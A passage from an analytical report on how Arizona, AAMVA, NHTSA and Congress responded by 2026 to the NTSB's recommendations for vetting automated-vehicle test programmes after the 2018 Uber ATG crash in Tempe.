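Yet in the same document, the Commerce Authority conceded much of the NTSB's case. It wrote that developers and the federal government had not agreed on what evidence should support a safety evaluation of a prototype, or on how to ensure that a prototype stays safe as it changes. It proposed to build one tool to assess whether a system was ready for public roads and another to monitor it once there. These would have let regulators check a system before and during testing, which is close to what the Board wanted from its task group. But Arizona was not offering to make companies pass an assessment before testing. The tools would also have measured how the car drove, whereas the Board was at least as worried about the person supervising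 it.

ADOT has defended its approach as cooperative. It told PAVE, for the group's *Profile* of the department, that collaboration is "critical to successfully testing and deploying" automated driving. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Arizona, praises Ducey's "innovative model" and says 13 companies have the state's permission to test and operate.

None of this amounted to a formal reply to the Board. In its letter of 11 December 2019, the NTSB had asked Ducey to respond within 90 days. On 1 February 2021, it still graded both recommendations "Open—Await Response". The grade was the same on 21 April 2026, when the Board updated its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* page. Oddly, this is milder than the "Unacceptable Response" given to NHTSA, which answered and gave its reasons. Arizona has the milder grade because the Board is still waiting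 to hear from it.

### What the 2021 law changed

On 24 March 2021 Ducey signed the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2813* (2021), which took effect that September. ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* notes that the law wrote much of the 2018 executive order into statute. For tests with a person in the car, the law requires a licensed driver who can take over. It does not require a risk plan, an expert review or any check that the driver is paying attention.

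Before a company operates cars with nobody at the wheel, the law also requires it to submit a written statement, much like the one in the 2018 order, and a plan for dealing with the police. ADOT can immediately order a company that has not submitted them to stop operating.

In some respects the law made testing harder to regulate. Cities and counties may not impose requirements on automated vehicles, so Tempe could not write its own rules after another crash. Among state agencies, only ADOT and the Department of Public Safety may enforce the law, and neither may adopt rules that are "unreasonable or unduly burdensome". A company could cite that phrase to challenge an application requirement like the one the Board proposed, although requiring a short risk plan would not seem unreasonable.

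The legislature also set out the "exclusive means" by which ADOT may restrict an automated vehicle for safety reasons, apart from orders over missing paperwork and separate rules for commercial vehicles. ADOT may request information if it has evidence that a vehicle is probably in unsafe mechanical condition and likely to endanger people. If ADOT then determines that the vehicle is unsafe, it must notify the company and give it time to certify that it has fixed the problem. ADOT can suspend the registration only if the certification does not arrive or proves untrue. The company can demand a hearing and go to court. Justia's *28-9708. Enforcement* (2025) contains the same procedure.

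This would be hard to apply to a case like Tempe. The Board found that the Volvo's mechanical condition played no part in the crash. The problems were with the software, the operator and the company's supervision. ADOT could argue that the law covers software, because it mentions adjustments to the automated driving system and "operational measures" as possible corrections. It would find it harder to argue that an operator watching television is a mechanical fault. A quick suspension like that of March 2018, the state's one decisive act after the crash, might now be open to challenge.

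### What a company must file in 2026

The current statute, the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, still requires no filing for a car with a licensed driver. In practice ADOT asks for one. On the form in ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITH Driver*, a company affirms three things before it starts:

- its vehicles meet federal and state requirements, including those on registration and insurance, and can obey traffic law
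- the person testing or operating the system may receive a citation if it breaks the law
- only trained people whom the company has authorised will operate or monitor the vehicles

ADOT promises to contact the applicant within 24 to 48 hours. Arizona now requires more than it did of Uber ATG, and the requirement for trained operators is new since the Board's report. But the company does not have to say on the form how it will keep those operators attentive or what will happen if they are not. Uber ATG trained its operators and used a car that met federal standards, so it could probably have signed the form in 2018 without changing anything.

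Tesla, for example, submitted its self-certification on 19 September 2025, and within days ADOT approved the company to test with safety drivers around Phoenix, according to ABC15's *Tesla gains ADOT approval to test autonomous vehicles in Arizona* (2025).

ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver* describes the two documents a company must send to test without a driver. The first is a law enforcement interaction plan, which explains to police and other emergency workers how to deal with the car. The second is the written statement, which covers the same subjects as in 2018: federal standards, a minimal risk condition, registration, licensing and insurance. The company also acknowledges in the statement that the car can obey traffic law and that the company may receive a citation if the car does not. Neither document has to include test results or an analysis of what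 might go wrong.

Supporters of the Arizona model can point to its record. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reported on a study that also found that robotaxis had their widest safety advantage over human drivers there. These findings are encouraging, but robotaxis in service are much more mature than the prototype Uber ATG was testing, and Phoenix has favourable weather. The findings therefore provide little evidence about whether Arizona would catch a badly run test programme.

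Arizona may also benefit from stricter regulators elsewhere. In November 2026, California's regulators intervened after two traffic incidents, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in every market (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). SB1417, a bill before Arizona's legislature that year, would have gone much further than the Board's recommendations. According to the tracker LegiPlex (2026), it provided for a "fallback-ready user" in the vehicle to take control if necessary. At the end of July, Arizona's statute still allowed cars to run with no human driver.

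### The motor vehicle administrators' guidelines

AAMVA responded more readily than Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the Board classified H-19-51 as "Closed—Acceptable Action" on 15 December 2020. AAMVA's first guidelines, from May 2018, had advised states to choose a lead agency and form a committee, but had not advised them to require or review a safety plan.

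The fourth edition of AAMVA's *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) recommends that a company obtain a permit before testing and submit its safety plan and a summary of its operators' training. Two other provisions would address weaknesses in the Board's proposal. First, a company must confirm that it has not modified an active safety system such as automatic emergency braking, or that the car still has the same capability. Uber ATG could not have truthfully confirmed either. Second, a company needs authorisation before making changes that would affect the accuracy of its application, so if Uber ATG had applied with two operators, it would have had to ask before removing one. AAMVA also suggests that states consider suspending a permit when a company fails to monitor its drivers properly.

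These rules would do more to prevent another crash like the one in Tempe than anything Arizona has adopted, but they are voluntary. AAMVA describes itself as neutral on whether states should regulate automated vehicles, and it offers the guidelines to those that choose to. In April 2026 the NTSB reported that many states still had no risk-management requirements for companies to meet before testing on public roads.

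## What NHTSA has done since 2020

In March 2020, NHTSA declined the Board's two recommendations, which were to require developers to report on safety before testing and to evaluate those reports. NHTSA kept working on automated driving, and the table compares its main measures since then with the two recommendations.

| Measure | Compulsory report before testing? | Evaluation by NHTSA? | Latest known stage |
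|---|---|---|---|
| AV TEST website (2020) | No | No | Launched in 2020 |
| Standing General Order (2021) | No, only after a crash | NHTSA reviews crashes | In force, amended in 2025 |
| AV STEP (2025) | No, voluntary | Yes, for those who joined | Withdrawn in June 2026 |
| Exemptions from federal standards | Only for vehicles that do not meet the standards | Yes | In force, widened in 2025 |
| ADS performance standard | Not in the published plan | Not yet settled | Before a first proposal |
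| National strategy (2026) | No | No | Published in September 2026 |

### A website and twenty-five questions

AV TEST (Automated Vehicle Transparency and Engagement for Safe Testing) is a website where companies can voluntarily share information about their road tests. In August 2020 the NTSB objected that nothing required companies to be specific about their tests. In February 2021 it added that a voluntary site could show only part of the testing in the country. It also said that companies largely ignored NHTSA's guidelines on what to submit because NHTSA did not evaluate the answers.

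On 3 December 2020 NHTSA published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which agencies use to seek views before drafting a rule. In it, NHTSA asked 25 questions about a framework for ADS safety, including whether to manage the risks through guidance, regulation or both. NHTSA built the framework around four functions of the software: sensing the surroundings, interpreting them, planning a path and controlling the car.

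The NTSB replied that these functions were necessary but not sufficient, because safety also depends on how the system interacts with people inside and outside the car. It had found drivers who were distracted and not supervising the automation in the Tempe crash and in four crashes of partially automated cars between 2016 and 2019. It therefore wanted the framework to cover the monitoring of drivers and operators, which it called critical during road tests. It also wanted a standard for collision avoidance systems, such as the one Uber ATG had switched off, because they could provide a second layer of protection when an ADS fails.

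In January 2025, NHTSA still had no performance standard for automated driving systems, and it wrote that the data, methods and metrics to support one did not yet exist.

### Compulsory reports, but only after a crash

The Standing General Order of 2021 requires the companies it names to tell NHTSA about alleged crashes involving an ADS or certain driver-assistance systems within a set time of learning about them. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency had previously heard of such crashes haphazardly, from the press, the police or companies that chose to contact it. With prompt and consistent reports, it can question a company quickly, look for trends and open an investigation.

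NHTSA amended the order for the third time in April 2025, effective 16 June. The amendment removed the requirement to report some kinds of crash that had seldom led to follow-up, and it changed some deadlines. Several companies no longer have to report the same crash, and a company no longer has to file a report for a month in which it had no crashes. Most crashes that were reportable before still are. From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance. These counts are not adjusted for mileage, so they do not measure how safe either technology is. By July 2026, NHTSA's contacts with companies under the amended order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

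NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a regulation. *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable, listed it among the rules still advancing in the summer of 2026.

The order has been useful, and it reaches companies that would never have volunteered anything. But companies only have to report after a crash. If the order had been in force at the time, Uber ATG would have had to report the 2018 collision in Tempe, but not its decision five months earlier to cut its crews from two operators to one. An operator can also look at a phone on trip after trip without causing a reportable crash. Minor crashes may give some warning, but they give less in a small test programme than in a large fleet, so a small programme's first serious crash may also be the first sign of trouble.

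### AV STEP: a review of safety cases

NHTSA came closest to meeting the Board's second request on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when it proposed AV STEP, a national programme for reviewing and overseeing vehicles with an ADS. The programme would have been voluntary and open to manufacturers, software developers, fleet operators and system integrators. Under NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), a vehicle that met the federal standards would still generally have needed no approval from the agency.

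The programme had two levels. Step 1 was generally for vehicles that rely on "fallback personnel", meaning specially trained people who continuously supervise a prototype and intervene when necessary. Step 2 was for vehicles that do not rely on them. NHTSA set different requirements for each because the risks differ when no person is there to make up for deficiencies in the software. The 2017 guidance had not distinguished between the two kinds of vehicle. Uber ATG's Volvo would have belonged in Step 1.

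An application would have worked roughly as follows:

1. The company describes its operations and where they will take place, along with its protocols for obeying traffic law, responding to system failures and dealing with other road users. It also supplies a plan for governing its data.
2. It prepares a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Aviation, nuclear energy and medical devices already use such cases.
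3. An independent body with relevant expertise assesses the safety case and the company's conformance to industry standards. The assessment covers organisation and operations as well as engineering.
4. NHTSA reviews the material, asks for more where necessary, and sets terms and conditions.
5. Once admitted, the company reports periodically and after certain events, and NHTSA publishes much of what it receives.

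Admission would have meant that the company had shown evidence of well-documented engineering and of the technical, operational and management resources to deal with safety concerns. It would not have been "an assurance of safety" or a guarantee that the company would supervise its operations as described. The lack of that guarantee matters for a case like Tempe, though an assessor examining Uber ATG would have had good reason to ask who watched the footage from its cars.

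The proposal also undercuts NHTSA's main argument from 2020. James Owens had declined to evaluate self-assessments because developers did not agree on how to do it. In 2025 NHTSA conceded that available tests still could not show conclusively whether an ADS was safe, but it proposed to review the rigour of the company's work anyway. The Board had suggested much the same "holistic" assessment as a substitute for testing the software. NHTSA also expected the reviews to produce data for a future standard.

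AV STEP gave companies little reason to join. It offered them a chance to build public trust and a new route to exemptions from the federal standards. But a company that tested its software in an ordinary car, as Uber ATG did, needed no exemption and could have kept testing without joining.

### Why NHTSA withdrew it

In late June 2026 NHTSA withdrew the proposal, citing public comments, its own re-evaluation and progress on other ADS initiatives. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA had meant the programme to bring a substantial share of ADS operations under its oversight, but the industry's response suggested that participation would be "minimal". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, warned that the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the benefit for most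 applicants. The ACES Mobility Coalition said the programme would add unnecessary reporting and new restrictions on operations, with no meaningful gain in safety.

Commenters also had doubts about the independent assessors the programme relied on. They disagreed about how the programme would fit with state and local rules. Some companies wanted a single federal programme, while other commenters supported state-by-state oversight.

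The National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory because it thought unproven technology should not operate on roads where conditions are unpredictable. If hardly anyone will join a voluntary programme, that is at least as good a reason to require participation as to drop the programme. NHTSA's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with its 2020 claim that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to advance safety.

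The industry's complaint about the burden has some merit, though. A safety case with an outside assessor and regular reports takes much more work than a self-assessment, and a small developer might struggle to pay for it. But the Board had asked for something less demanding. NHTSA could have dropped the outside assessor, kept the review for Step 1 and required only a plan for supervising the test.

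### The vehicles NHTSA does review in advance

A vehicle that does not meet every federal standard, for example because it has no steering wheel, needs an exemption. In these cases NHTSA does examine a company's plans before the vehicle goes on the road. From 2016 to 2025 it granted special exemptions, mostly useful for research and demonstrations, for more than 460 imported vehicles with an ADS. These vehicles took part in over 360 projects in 31 states. In April 2025 NHTSA opened the special exemptions to vehicles built in the United States. It typically asks the applicant follow-up questions, then sends a decision letter with the terms on which the vehicle may run.

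NHTSA has adopted a more flexible arrangement for commercial services. It grants a general exemption together with an "operational authorization" suited to what the system can do at the time, and it can widen or change the terms later. In July 2026 it allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years under this arrangement, as Fischer (2026) reported for the law firm Holland & Knight in *Green Lights and Red Flags*.

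This resembles the "ongoing evaluation" in H-19-48 and shows that NHTSA can review an ADS operation without waiting for a consensus on how to measure safety. But unusual hardware triggers the review, regardless of how mature the software is. An early prototype in a factory-built Volvo doesn't need federal permission, even though a fairly mature robotaxi without pedals does.

Fewer vehicles may also need an exemption. Between March and June 2026 NHTSA proposed to adapt its standards on gear displays, windscreens, tyre placards and brakes to vehicles without manual controls. NHTSA says the changes would keep safety performance at its existing level, and there is little point in requiring windscreen wipers on a vehicle with no driver. But each change removes a reason for a company to seek an exemption, and with it an occasion for NHTSA to look at the company's plans.

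### A driving test for software

On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for ADS, which it expects to become one or more Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The Office of Management and Budget lists a project called "ADS Performance Assessment" (RIN 2127-AM99) at the prerule stage, with an advance notice planned for October 2026. NHTSA intends to identify "behavioral competencies", the things an ADS must be able to do on the road, and to devise objective, repeatable tests for each. It would also choose metrics to predict and track safety. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that NHTSA was still developing the notice in early September. After the notice, NHTSA would have to issue a proposed rule and then a final rule.

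Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. This is probably the same project. NHTSA has also begun a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia to work on a national performance standard, so a finished standard is unlikely soon.

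Such a standard could eventually provide the "vision test" that Robert Sumwalt said in 2019 was missing. It would do less to make test programmes safer, because testing how the software drives does not measure whether the person behind the wheel is watching. The published plan does not mention test operators or a report before testing.

Other governments have moved towards safety cases, with American support. On 24 June 2026 the United States voted with China, Japan and Europe for a United Nations technical regulation on ADS. The draft on which NHTSA sought comments required manufacturers to submit a valid safety case and to have a safety management system, an organised process for finding and controlling risks. In the same week NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, its own programme for reviewing safety cases. In its July notice, NHTSA calls the regulation a roadmap for manufacturers and announces no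 American rule to put it into effect.

### The national strategy and the next guidance

The US Department of Transportation published its national strategy for automated vehicles on 3 September 2026. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the department promises the first safety standards for "automated vehicle competency" and fewer barriers to deployment. The strategy imposes no new duties and leaves the division of authority between NHTSA and the states unchanged.

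NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance to replace the 2017 document. Fischer expects it to cover remote operation, software updates, encounters with emergency services and safety management systems. Safety management systems bear directly on Uber ATG's failings before the crash. But companies could ignore the guidance, as most developers ignored the invitation to file a self-assessment.

NHTSA still had its index of self-assessments online in August 2026. The September strategy supersedes the department's earlier policy statements, according to Fischer, but the replacement for the 2017 guidance is still in preparation. Until that replacement appears, it is not clear whether NHTSA will keep asking for self-assessments.

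*A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), from the National Association of City Transportation Officials, accompanied a list of recommendations to NHTSA for safe and accessible deployment in urban areas. As with the crash-reporting order, NHTSA was responding to a problem that had already appeared on the road when it wrote to developers on 8 July 2026. It had found a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. It told developers to bring solutions to meetings that month and threatened to use its enforcement powers, but set no performance standard.

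### Bills in Congress

Congress could impose requirements that NHTSA has not. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, introduced in the House, would create a federal framework for automated vehicles and require manufacturers to produce a safety case. But the House committee left it out of the BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport funding bill the committee advanced in the spring, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026). The funding bill does require a safety case for automated trucks. The manufacturer would lead that process, so its value as oversight would depend on whether a federal agency examined the result.

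On 22 July Secretary Duffy asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and for a voluntary pilot programme with authority to override state laws. Relief from state rules would give companies a stronger reason to volunteer than AV STEP did. But states such as California currently do most of the reviewing before tests, so if the pilot replaced their permits without an equally careful federal review, a test programme like Uber ATG's could face less scrutiny than it would now. Duffy's request, as Fischer quotes it, does not specify what a company would have to show to join.

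Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act is narrower. It would require operators to run a 24-hour emergency hotline and keep their vehicles out of areas the authorities close off. It would also give NHTSA two years to write minimum standards for how the vehicles support emergency workers. At the end of July 2026, the bill had only been introduced.

### The two recommendations in 2026

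H-19-47 and H-19-48 were still open in June 2026, according to NHTSA's list of the Board's recommendations. The list also includes a later recommendation, H-20-010, that NHTSA consider school buses when it examines self-assessments, although NHTSA has no process for examining self-assessments. A 2017 request that NHTSA standardise data from automated vehicles and make manufacturers report incidents also remains open, despite the Standing General Order.

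NHTSA notes on the list that the Board's recommendations often involve rulemaking, which can take many years. That would explain a delay, but the agency's July 2026 account of its work on automated vehicles includes no rule requiring self-assessments and no process for evaluating them.
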